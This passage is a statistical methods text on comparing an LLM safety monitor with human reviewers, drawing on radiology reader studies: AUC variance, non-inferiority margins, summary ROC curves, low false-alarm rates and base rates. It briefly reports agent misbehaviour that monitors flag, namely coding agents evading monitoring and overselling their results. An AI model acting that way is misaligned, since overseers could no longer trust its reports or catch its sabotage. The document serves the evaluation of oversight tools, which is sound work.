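Treating the monitor's AUC as a constant leaves out its variance and its covariance with the reviewers' AUC. The error bar is then too narrow if the variance is more than twice the covariance, which is likely when different transcripts are difficult for the monitor and the reviewers. If the same transcripts are difficult for both, the error bar can be too wide, because much of the error cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other.

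### Subtracting the monitor from each reviewer

Chakraborty's solution is to work with differences from the start. For a panel of r reviewers, the steps are:

1. Compute the AUC of the monitor and of each reviewer on the same cases.
2. Subtract the monitor's AUC from each reviewer's, which gives r differences.
3. Compute the average difference, D, and the sample variance of the differences, MS(R).
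4. Leave out one case at a time and recompute all the differences. Use the jackknife formula from the previous section to estimate the covariance between two reviewers' differences, and average it over all pairs of reviewers. This is Cov2 for the differences.
5. Compute F = rD² / [MS(R) + r max(Cov2, 0)].
6. Compare F with an F distribution that has 1 and (r − 1) × {[MS(R) + r max(Cov2, 0)] / MS(R)}² degrees of freedom.

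The 95% confidence interval is D ± t × √(denominator / r), where t is the critical value from the t distribution with the second number of degrees of freedom.

The monitor's sampling error enters at the fourth step. The monitor's AUC is subtracted from every reviewer's AUC, so if leaving out one transcript raises the monitor's AUC, all r differences fall together. Cov2 includes that shared movement, but MS(R) doesn't, because subtracting the same number from every reviewer's AUC leaves the spread among them unchanged.

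Dropping the Cov2 term treats the cases as fixed and gives the square of the ordinary t statistic. To treat the reviewers as fixed instead, the analyst can adapt the single-condition formula in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*. The denominator becomes Var + (r − 1) max(Cov2, 0), where Var is the error variance of one reviewer's difference. The statistic is then compared with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

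### Nine radiologists and one program

Chakraborty applied the method to a dataset similar to Hupse's, with nine radiologists and 200 mammograms. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.849 and the program's was 0.817, a difference of 0.032. MS(R) was 0.000878 and Cov2 was 0.000924.

With the mammograms treated as fixed, the denominator of F is 0.000878. F is 10.3 on 1 and 8 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.012, and the 95% interval for the radiologists' advantage runs from 0.009 to 0.055. With the mammograms treated as a sample, the denominator is 0.000878 + 9 × 0.000924 = 0.00919. F falls to just under 1, the p-value rises to 0.32, and the interval runs from −0.031 to 0.094. So the radiologists did better than the program on these 200 mammograms, but the data don't show that radiologists would do better on other mammograms.

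The term for the cases, 9 × 0.000924, makes up 90% of the denominator. The other 10% is MS(R), which includes both differences in skill and errors that one radiologist made on these particular mammograms but would not have made on others. Chakraborty's estimate of Var is 0.0014, so these individual errors account for about 0.0014 − 0.0009 = 0.0005 of MS(R). That leaves a variance of 0.0004 for true differences among the radiologists, or a standard deviation of 0.02.

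Adding more radiologists would therefore have helped little. Even an unlimited number would have reduced the standard error of the average difference only from 0.032 to 0.030, the square root of Cov2. A difference of 0.032 would still be about one standard error, with a p-value of 0.30. Treating the nine radiologists as fixed also changes the result little, giving a p-value of 0.31.

Most of this error comes from the program, because it is a single reader and its mistakes are not averaged out. Averaging over nine radiologists cancels much of the error peculiar to each. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a variance of about 0.0010 for the program's AUC. The error common to the radiologists adds about 0.0004, and twice the covariance between radiologists and program subtracts 0.0005.

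Chakraborty also analyzed three measures that count a cancer as found only if the reader marked its location.

| Measure | Radiologists | Program | p, cases fixed | p, cases random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| Cancers located, at 5% false alarms | 0.493 | 0.450 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Cancers located, at 20% false alarms | 0.710 | 0.592 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| Cancers located, with no limit on false alarms | 0.783 | 0.675 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

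The program fell further behind when it had to mark the right place, and two of these differences remain significant when the mammograms are treated as a sample. An LLM monitor faces a similar requirement if it has to quote the step it flags, as in the second setting of *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Researchers have to choose both the measure and the analysis in advance.

### Entering the monitor as copied readers

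Most MRMC software expects each reader to judge the cases under two conditions. In 2016, Kooi and colleagues compared four radiologists with one algorithm on 398 regions cut from mammograms. To use the software, they copied the algorithm's scores four times, so that the radiologists counted as four readers under one condition and the copies as the same four readers under the other. The analysis gave a p-value of 0.253. According to Chakraborty, one of the researchers had asked several experts whether this was valid, and they thought it probably was but weren't sure.

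The p-value is correct. In the two-condition formulas from the previous section, MS(T) is half of rD², MS(T\*R) is half the variance of the differences, and Cov2 − Cov3 is half the Cov2 that Chakraborty computes from the differences. The factor of one half cancels in F and in its degrees of freedom, so both methods give the same p-value. For the nine radiologists, F, the degrees of freedom and the p-value differed only by rounding.

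However, the variance components are wrong. The copied-reader analysis estimated the variance in general skill among the nine radiologists, Var(R), as zero, although their AUCs clearly differed. This follows from the formula, though Chakraborty could only speculate about the reason. The model estimates Var(R) from the tendency of readers who do well under one condition to do well under the other, and no such tendency can appear when all the copies have the same AUC. Cov1 also equals Cov3, because a radiologist is no more closely related to one copy than to another. Cov2 averages the radiologists' shared error with the variance of the program's own AUC, so it exceeds Cov1, although Chakraborty expects the reverse in an ordinary study. Chakraborty warns against ever using these estimates to plan the size of a new study.

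Copying is no longer necessary, because Chakraborty's R package *RJafroc* has a function for comparing a single monitor with a panel. *Comparing human and AI performance in medical machine learning* (McKinney, 2022) presents a free Python library from Google that can compare an algorithm with a panel, or compare readers under two conditions. The library can also simulate scores to help plan a study.

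All these methods need reference labels. When nobody can establish the correct labels, researchers can still estimate how closely a monitor would agree with people. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) estimates how well one fixed AI would agree with future readers, and its uncertainty accounts for variation among those readers.

### 552 readers and 120 examinations

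Britain's breast screening programme tests its staff with PERFORMS, a scheme in which everyone reads the same sets of 60 difficult examinations. *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm* (Chen, Taib and Darker, 2023) compared a commercial AI with 552 people on two of these sets, which all of them had read. These readers made up 68% of the programme's readers, and 315 of them were radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023).

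The AI had an AUC of 0.93 and the people averaged 0.88, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). With 552 readers, differences among people contribute almost nothing to the error. Even if their AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.05, their average would have a standard error of only 0.002. Most of the error comes from the small number of cases, since the two sets contained only 70 breasts with cancer and 170 without. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the AI's AUC, and the published p-value implies one of about 0.035 for the difference.

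A later study, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), compared the same AI with 1,258 people on ten sets containing 318 breasts with cancer and 882 without. The AI had an AUC of 0.942 and the people averaged 0.878 (p < 0.01). The gap was slightly larger than in the first study, but the main change was that this study had five times as many examinations. The ten sets probably include the original two, so this study extends the first more than it independently replicates it. The AI's maker funded the work but had no other part in it.

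This study also directly shows how much error comes from the choice of cases. About 700 people read each set, so the error from sampling readers was negligible, but the average human AUC still had a standard deviation of 0.029 across sets. A reader study with one set of 60 examinations could therefore have put human performance at 0.85 or 0.91, however many people took part.

The published test may understate the strength of the evidence. Taib and colleagues calculated a z-score for each of the ten sets and combined them into a single z of 2.98. Their figures imply a standard error, over all ten sets, of about 0.007 for the AI's AUC and 0.009 for the human average. Unless the errors of people and AI tend to go in opposite directions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.012, so a gap of 0.064 would be more than five standard errors. The combined z may be lower because the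 z-scores measured the AI's position within the spread of individual readers. Showing that the AI stands out among individual readers is harder than showing that it beats their average.

### Repeated runs and several monitors

Chakraborty treats a CAD program's AUC on a given set of cases as fixed because its output varies even less from run to run than a radiologist's does. An LLM monitor with a temperature above zero may vary more. The analysis then depends on how the developer will use the monitor:

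- If the deployed monitor will read each transcript once, run it several times in the study, compute an AUC for each run, and subtract the average of these AUCs from each reviewer's.
- If the deployed monitor will average its scores over several runs, which can improve its ranking of transcripts, average the scores first and compute one AUC from them.

Randomness that affects each transcript separately needs no extra term, because it acts like one more feature of the transcript and the jackknife accounts for it. Other randomness affects a whole run at once, for example when the developer draws new worked examples for the prompt each time. The analyst can then add rs²/k to the denominator of F, where k is the number of runs and s² is the variance of the AUC among them. This is slightly too cautious, because s² also includes the transcript-level randomness that Cov2 already covers.

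Researchers who test several monitors against the same panel also have to allow for the number of tests. If five monitors are all exactly as good as the panel, and the tests are independent at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 23%. In practice the tests are not independent, since they share a panel and a set of transcripts, but the problem remains. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's version gives the same protection against false differences and can detect more real ones. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

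Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Without correction, four monitors differ significantly from the panel. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01, only one does. Holm's first three thresholds are 0.0100, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first two differences are significant. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used Holm's correction differently, to test one AI aid on three measures of performance.

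Two monitors may be equally good even if one differs significantly from the panel and the other does not. Only a direct comparison of the two monitors can show which is better. This comparison may also be more precise than comparing each monitor with the panel, because monitors often make the same mistakes.

For a claim about LLM monitors in general, the monitors are a second sample of readers. With r people and m monitors, each group has its own MS(R) and Cov2. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then

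MS(R)ₚₑₒₚₗₑ/r + MS(R)ₘₒₙᵢₜₒᵣₛ/m + Cov2ₚₑₒₚₗₑ + Cov2ₘₒₙᵢₜₒᵣₛ − 2Cov3

where Cov3 is the covariance between the errors of a person and a monitor.

### Better, no worse, or the same

A p-value of 0.32 does not show that the program and the nine radiologists are equally good. Showing that a monitor is about as good as people requires a margin, M, which is the largest difference that the researchers would accept as unimportant. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's AUC minus the panel's average can then support three claims:

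- *Superiority*: the monitor is better than the panel. The whole interval lies above zero.
- *Non-inferiority*: the monitor is not worse than the panel by M or more. The whole interval lies above −M.
- *Equivalence*: the monitor is neither better nor worse by M or more. The whole interval lies between −M and M.

Hillis and Schartz give the same rule for non-inferiority in MRMC studies. A 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. For equivalence, analysts often use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%.

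A worked example for Gallas's software, iMRMC (2023), shows that the same data can support a claim of non-inferiority but not one of superiority. A simulated AI had an AUC of 0.750 and a panel of radiologists had 0.738, with a standard error of 0.030 for the difference. The superiority test divides the difference of 0.012 by 0.030, which gives a t statistic of 0.4, far from significant. The non-inferiority test, with a margin of 0.05, divides 0.012 + 0.05 by 0.030, which gives 2.1 and a p-value of 0.038. The AI's AUC again contributed more variance than the panel's, 0.0011 against 0.0005. Treating the AI's AUC as a constant would have raised the non-inferiority statistic from 2.1 to 2.8.

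Two other medical studies show the range of results. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* compared an AI with 18 radiologists on three-dimensional mammograms. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), known as PANORAMA, used CT scans. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* reports an AUC of 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists. It also says the investigators set a margin of 0.05 in advance. EMJ's *AI Outperforms Radiologists in Pancreatic Cancer Detection* gives a p-value of 0.001 for superiority. The table applies a margin of 0.05 to all four studies. Intervals marked "about" are rough estimates from the published p-values.

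| Study | AI minus people | 95% interval | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine radiologists | −0.032 | −0.094 to 0.031 | No | No | No |
| PERFORMS, two sets | 0.05 | about −0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes | No |
| Three-dimensional mammograms | 0.007 | −0.048 to 0.062 | No | Barely | No |
| PANORAMA | 0.04 | about 0.02 to 0.06 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four shows equivalence, although RSNA wrote in its headline about PERFORMS that the AI "performs comparably". Chen and colleagues noted that their test sets were too small to demonstrate equivalence.

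The study of three-dimensional mammograms reports its AI as "statistically non-inferior (*p* = 0.8115)", which looks like a mistake. A test for any difference would give a p-value of about 0.81 here, but a high p-value from that test is not evidence of non-inferiority. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05 would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

Researchers can test for non-inferiority first and then for superiority without a further correction for multiple testing, because a monitor that is better than the panel is also not worse. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports tests planned in this order, with a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

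### Justifying the margin

A margin chosen after seeing the data proves nothing, because a large enough margin makes any monitor non-inferior. Choosing one in advance is still difficult. In an online discussion, *How do I do a non-inferiority study*, Gallas wrote that there is no right answer, that 0.05 in AUC is reasonable, and that 0.10 sounds "big enough to drive a truck through". Kyoung Ho Lee, a clinical researcher, objected to any margin in AUC, arguing that practitioners don't use the AUC, so nobody can say how large a loss would be harmless. Lee preferred to ask how many percentage points of sensitivity doctors would give up if specificity stayed the same. Gallas replied that the AUC is useful for studies of people because each person applies a different threshold, and the same person may apply a different one in a study than at work.

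Lee's objection seems stronger for an automated monitor, since the developer sets the threshold and can work out how much harm a missed case would do. The same margin in AUC also represents a larger relative increase in ranking errors when the panel's AUC is higher. If the panel's AUC is 0.95, it ranks 5% of harmful-benign pairs wrongly, and a monitor at 0.90 ranks 10% wrongly, which is twice as many. If the panel's AUC is 0.70, a monitor at 0.65 raises the share only from 30% to 35%.

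The margin should also depend on the monitor's other advantages, such as coverage. If reviewers have time to read only a random 5% of transcripts and catch 80% of the harmful ones they read, they catch 4% of all harmful transcripts. A monitor that reads every transcript and catches 70% of the harmful ones catches far more, so a margin of ten percentage points would be easy to defend. The same margin would be hard to defend if the reviewers already read every transcript.

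When developers replace their monitor often and only require each new one to be non-inferior to the last, small losses can add up. With a margin of 0.05, four replacements that each lose 0.04 could all pass, for a total loss of 0.16. Developers can prevent this by comparing each new monitor with the original panel's results on the same cases.

### When to compare people with and without the monitor

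If the monitor will block actions automatically, the developer only needs to know how well it performs on its own. If an engineer will see its verdict and then decide, the developer needs to know how well engineers decide with its help, which the monitor's own AUC doesn't measure.

In the study by Twilt and colleagues, 61 readers looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans. Their average AUC was 0.882 unaided and 0.916 with an AI's help, while the AI alone had 0.947. The aided readers apparently overruled the AI too often to match it, though Twilt and colleagues didn't test the difference between them and the AI alone. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found no significant improvement from AI help, with an AUC of 0.86 without it and 0.87 with it (p = 0.74).

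*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) suggests that whether people add anything to a good monitor depends on how much better the monitor is than they are. It models arrangements in which an AI decides the clearest cases and a radiologist reads the rest. On one set of mammograms, where the AI was much better than the radiologists, every arrangement improved on the radiologists but none matched the AI alone. When the two are more evenly matched, combining them can do better than using either alone.

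Comparing people with and without AI support is also more precise than comparing them with the AI alone. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a systematic review, describes a 2019 study by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues that made both comparisons on 240 examinations. Radiologists' AUC rose by 0.02 with AI support (p = 0.002). The AI alone also differed from the unaided radiologists by 0.02, but with a p-value of 0.33. Judging by these p-values, the standard error was about three times as large in the second comparison. Most of the error cancels when the same radiologists read the same images twice, but less cancels when the AI reads alone, because it makes different mistakes.

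Chakraborty objects that comparing reviewers with and without the monitor's help is too easy a test for the monitor. Its score doesn't drop when it misses a case that the reviewer catches anyway, or when it raises a false alarm that the reviewer ignores. A developer who later removes the reviewer would be relying on a monitor whose own failures nobody has measured. Scoring the same transcripts with the monitor alone takes little extra work, and the reviewers' unaided readings can be used in both comparisons.

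## Which measure to compare: AUC, yes-or-no flags and low false-alarm rates

An AUC requires a score for every case. Monitors routinely produce scores, but reviewers usually just approve or reject what they read. Each reviewer therefore has one catch rate and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point on a ROC plot, whereas the monitor has a whole curve. How researchers handle this difference can determine whether the reviewers or the monitor look better.

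### Averaging reviewers' flags

Many researchers average the reviewers' catch rates, average their false-alarm rates, and plot the resulting point beside the model's ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review that found this kind of averaging in at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI models. They argue that it consistently understates people's performance but not the model's.

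For example, three hypothetical reviewers could be equally good at distinguishing harmful transcripts from benign ones and differ only in how readily they flag a transcript. They would share an ROC curve, here one on which the catch rate is the fourth root of the false-alarm rate, which gives an AUC of 0.80.

| Reviewer | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.6% | 40% |
| Middling | 13.0% | 60% |
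| Quick to flag | 41.0% | 80% |
| Average | 18.8% | 60% |

The average has the same catch rate as the middle reviewer but nearly 50% more false alarms. At the average's false-alarm rate of 18.8%, the reviewers' curve has a higher catch rate, 66%. The average lies below the curve because the curve flattens as it rises, so averaging different points on it always gives a point below it. The gap grows as the reviewers' thresholds differ more.

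At each reviewer's own false-alarm rate, a monitor with a curve of the same type and an AUC of 0.78 would catch two to four percentage points fewer harmful transcripts than that reviewer does. Yet it would seem to beat the average reviewer, because it would catch 62% of harmful transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 18.8%.

If a company gives each transcript to one of these three reviewers at random, it should expect the averaged catch rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 18.8%. The monitor would improve on that, but the company could improve more by getting its reviewers to use the same threshold for flagging.

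### Summary ROC curves

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose a remedy from meta-analysis, where researchers combine studies that used different thresholds for the same medical test. They fit a *summary ROC curve* through the reviewers' points and compare the area under it with the model's AUC. The software needs only four counts per reviewer: harmful cases flagged, harmful cases missed, benign cases flagged and benign cases passed.

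The model they used assumes that the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate raised to a power θ, which gives an AUC of 1/(1 + θ). A reviewer's θ is the logarithm of the catch rate divided by the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. θ is 0.25 for each of the three invented reviewers, so the summary curve gives the same AUC as theirs, 0.80. The averaged point has a θ of 0.31, which would give an AUC of 0.77.

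Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalyzed five well-known medical studies, mostly by reading the doctors' points off published graphs. In one study, 22 dermatologists decided whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. Their averaged point fell below the curve of an AI with an AUC of 0.94, but their summary curve had an AUC of 0.97, and only four of the 22 did worse than the averaged point. In another study, an AI had seemed significantly better than four radiologists at detecting pneumonia. The radiologists' averaged point was close to their summary curve, but the curve's AUC of 0.73 had a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the AI's 0.77.

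These areas depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *Empirical Likelihood Based Summary ROC Curve for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Studies* (2018) points out that a few points are almost never enough to recover an individual ROC curve without further assumptions. The cautious reviewer's point implies an AUC of 0.80 under the power formula, but 0.88 if we assume that suspicion follows normal distributions with equal spread for harmful and benign transcripts. That gap is larger than many of the differences researchers hope to detect. The fitting method also matters. *Hierarchical multinomial processing tree models for meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2023) notes that critics have found the conclusions from an older regression method unreliable.

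The confidence intervals are also doubtful, although Oakden-Rayner and Palmer write that the method automatically accounts for variation in both readers and cases. Standard meta-analysis assumes that every study had its own patients, but reviewers in a fully crossed design all judge the same cases. The model therefore leaves out the covariance between reviewers' errors, which the Obuchowski–Rockette method estimates as Cov2. In Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's reanalysis of a study of knee scans, the doctors' interval runs from 0.937 to 0.969 and the AI's from 0.895 to 0.980. Averaging over several doctors explains some of the difference in width, but the missing covariance may explain some too. Resampling both reviewers and cases, and refitting the curve each time, would include this covariance.

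Researchers can also avoid fitting a curve to the reviewers. For each reviewer, they can find the monitor's catch rate at that reviewer's false-alarm rate and subtract it from the reviewer's catch rate. With the three invented reviewers and the monitor at 0.78, the differences average 3.5 percentage points in the reviewers' favour. This comparison needs no assumption about how a reviewer would behave at another threshold. The bootstrap is safer than the jackknife for calculating the error bar, because the monitor's catch rate at a given false-alarm rate can jump when a single benign case is removed.

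### Asking people for graded scores

If reviewers give suspicion scores, each reviewer has an ROC curve. The National Academies favour the AUC for ranking systems because data from a single threshold don't show how the systems would compare at others. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, has readers make a yes-or-no decision before giving a score, so that the study also records the realistic decision. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both decisions and scores, and found a modest rise in AUC with AI help but no significant change in the accuracy of the decisions.

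Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that doctors don't use such scales in practice and have no experience with them, so the laboratory task may not reflect their work. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a study in which readers misused the scale. Ten radiologists looked for polyps in colon scans, with and without computer assistance, and scored their confidence from 1 to 100. They gave scores only where they thought they saw a polyp, although the instructions asked them to score doubtful findings too. The researchers entered zero for patients without a score, which made zero the most common score for every reader whose scores they plotted.

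Software then had to draw smooth curves through very few points. One radiologist's AUC was 0.74 when computed directly from pairs of cases, but 0.92 or 0.95 with two fitted curves. Another had only two false positives, with scores of 40 and 50. Raising both scores to 70 increased the AUC from 0.84 to 0.96, even though it should have lowered the AUC or left it unchanged, since it made two healthy patients look more suspicious. The researchers concluded that sensitivity and specificity were more reliable for this kind of task.

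Reviewers looking for sabotage in agent transcripts could easily behave like these radiologists and give zero to everything that looks normal. Requiring a score for every transcript and computing the AUC from pairs avoids the worst of these problems. If a reviewer still uses only two scores, the AUC equals (1 + catch rate − false-alarm rate)/2. For the middling reviewer that is 0.74, although the AUC of the underlying curve is 0.80. An AUC computed from flags is therefore no fairer to human reviewers than an averaged point.

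### One AUC per reader, or one for the panel

When several people score the cases, we can get a single AUC in three ways. We can compute each reader's AUC and average them, as MRMC analysis normally does. We can pool all the ratings as if one person had given them. Or we can average the scores for each case and compute the AUC of those averages, which treats the panel as a committee.

The grid of four reviewers and six transcripts from the first section gives a different answer with each measure. The last column shows the results if reviewer C, who ranked all the transcripts correctly, had used only the lower half of the scale, with every score halved.

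| Method | Original scores | C's scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four AUCs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| AUC of the 24 pooled ratings | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| AUC of the averaged scores | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Halving C's scores doesn't change C's ranking, so the mean of the AUCs stays the same. The pooled AUC falls because pooling also compares one person's score for a harmful transcript with another person's score for a benign one. C's 25 for the third harmful transcript is now lower than A's 30 for the second benign one. Even if two reviewers each rank the transcripts perfectly, their pooled AUC can be as low as 0.75 when one gives two harmful transcripts 40 and 30 and two benign ones 20 and 10, while the other gives the same transcripts 90, 80, 70 and 60.

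The choice should depend on how the company will use the scores. The mean of the reviewers' AUCs describes a typical reviewer working alone. The pooled AUC is appropriate only if raw scores from different people will go into one queue with a common threshold. The committee's AUC applies if several people will score every transcript. It is often the highest because individual errors partly cancel, so a monitor with a lower AUC than the committee may still have a higher one than most of its members. *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance* reports an AUC of 0.922 for the mean of five readers' scores and 0.923 for the median, which is the same as a majority vote at each threshold.

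### Low false-alarm rates

The AUC covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but a developer whose agents produce thousands of transcripts a day can tolerate false alarms on only a small fraction of them. Two monitors with the same AUC can have very different catch rates at low false-alarm rates. The power curve with an AUC of 0.80 has a catch rate of 32% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A monitor with the same AUC but normally distributed scores of equal spread would catch only 13% at that rate.

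Catch rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, such as those McKenzie and colleagues reported for their probes, are hard to estimate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) explains that an observed false-alarm rate can change only in steps of one divided by the number of benign cases. With 100 benign transcripts, a 1% rate allows one false alarm, so the threshold must lie between the two highest benign scores. Replacing one unusual transcript can change the threshold substantially. Even at a threshold chosen beforehand, one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%.

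Estimating a false-alarm rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² independent benign cases. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, that is about 1,500 cases. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, it is about 15,000.

If a monitor raises no false alarms on n benign cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 benign cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) measured false alarms on 34 agent traces that people had labelled as aligned. Even with no false alarms on those traces, the upper limit would be about 8%.

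Harmful cases matter too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 labelled positives are enough to estimate a catch rate of about 85% to within 8.5 points. But that assumes a fixed threshold. When the threshold itself comes from the benign sample, the variance of the catch rate is approximately

catch rate × (1 − catch rate)/n_harmful + slope² × p(1 − p)/n_benign

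where p is the target false-alarm rate and the slope is that of the ROC curve at p. ROC curves are usually steep near zero. On the power curve, the slope at 1% is about 8, so an error of 0.1 points in the false-alarm rate changes the catch rate by 0.8 points. With 100 harmful and 100 benign transcripts, the standard error of the catch rate is 9 points, mostly because of the benign ones. Increasing the benign transcripts to 1,500 reduces it to 5 points.

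### Partial areas and Chakraborty's objection

The *partial AUC* is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average catch rate over the range. For the power curve, the average is 25% up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 53% up to 20%. *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software* used the range from 0 to 20% because screening requires few false alarms. It also reported the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. Hillis and Schartz list both kinds of measure among those that work with the Obuchowski–Rockette method.

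Chakraborty objects that the conclusion can depend on the chosen limit on false alarms. In *Standalone CAD*, the CAD program was significantly worse than the nine radiologists at locating cancers when the limit was 20%, but not when it was 5%. Partial measures also ignore some of the data, which makes their estimates less precise. The 95% interval for the radiologists' advantage ran from −0.16 to 0.24 at the 5% limit, about twice as wide as with no limit. Chakraborty also argues that partial areas ["lose their meaning"](#) when readers may mark any number of suspicious places on an image, because the horizontal axis then has no upper end and experts don't move as far along it as beginners.

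That argument, from *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, doesn't apply to monitors that give each transcript one score, because their false-alarm rate can't exceed 100%.

A deployed monitor runs only at low false-alarm rates, which answers the first objection. If one monitor is better at a 1% false-alarm rate and another at 40%, the developer should choose the first, even if the second has the higher AUC. The cut-off is not arbitrary if the developer derives it from the number of false alarms that staff can handle and fixes it before seeing the results. The loss of precision remains, and only more benign cases can fix it. For a monitor that will run at a known false-alarm rate, the catch rate at that point seems the better main measure if the study has enough benign cases to estimate it, but with only 100 benign cases the AUC is safer.

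### Setting the threshold on separate data

A threshold chosen on the test cases makes the monitor look better than it is. Suppose a developer sets it just above the second-highest of 100 benign scores, so that the monitor flags one benign transcript in 100. A new benign transcript is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and two of those places are above the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate on new transcripts is therefore 2/101, about twice the observed 1%. The comparison is also unfair to the reviewers, who can't adjust their thresholds after seeing the answers.

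Using separate data removes this bias, but the threshold may still fail on new kinds of cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that judges AI agents' replies by text similarity. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 calibration replies for either of two models. On benign replies to new request templates in new source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 for one model and 69 of 192 for the other. Chance can't explain the increase, since zero alerts in 192 replies puts the alert rate on calibration cases below about 2%.

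Smaller shifts in the false-alarm rate also matter when the target rate is very low. In *NormDetect* (2026), an existing detector of machine-written text flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the rate its threshold was supposed to give. For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted their own detector's threshold so that it also flagged 21. The two detectors then caught about the same share of machine-written text. Because the researchers had chosen that threshold using the evaluation data, they treated the result only as a diagnostic. Matching false alarms is a reasonable way to compare two detectors, but it doesn't show what false-alarm rate either would have in use.

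### When harm is rare

Catch rates and false-alarm rates don't depend on how common harm is, but the share of flags that are correct does. If a fraction π of transcripts is harmful, that share is

π × catch rate / [π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1% of items are fake, only about 48% of its flags are correct. The table applies the same two rates to other settings.

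| Share of harmful cases | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 99% |
| 8% | 89% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misbehaviour before it happens, uses the 8% base rate to represent deployment. It calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. At that base rate, a monitor that just meets the first condition needs a false-alarm rate below 2.8% to meet the second. None of the models tested balanced the two well enough for reliable deployment.

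The two lower figures are close to the rates that Zhang (2026) reports in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, based on about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An LLM judge flagged 1.9% of public sessions for severe evasion of monitoring and 1.8% for severe overselling of results. In sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. These rates include the judge's false alarms. If the judge had falsely flagged 1% of benign sessions, half of the flags in public sessions could be errors. But it flagged almost none of Transluce's sessions for evading monitoring, so its false-alarm rate was very low at least there.

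Some monitors already work with far fewer alerts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, and that deliberate testing caused many of those alerts. The monitor's false-alarm rate at that severity must be below 0.01%, and hardly any test set is large enough to measure a rate that low. The number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

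### MRMC analysis of yes-or-no decisions

Comparisons of yes-or-no flags must account for variation in both readers and cases, just as comparisons of AUCs must. The analysis uses only the harmful cases for the catch rate and only the benign cases for the false-alarm rate. Song, Xu and Xiong, in *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, review six methods, including the bootstrap, Gallas's U-statistics and the Obuchowski–Rockette method. Most apply directly to flags when each reader's catch rate replaces the AUC.

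Suppose a score of 50 or more in the small grid counts as a flag. Reviewers A, B, C and D then catch two, two, three and one of the three harmful transcripts, an average of 67%. Treating the 12 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 14 percentage points. Applying Gallas's method to these decisions gives a variance of 0.444 − 0.389 = 0.056 and a standard error of 24 points. The first standard error is too small because all four reviewers caught the first transcript and only one caught the third.

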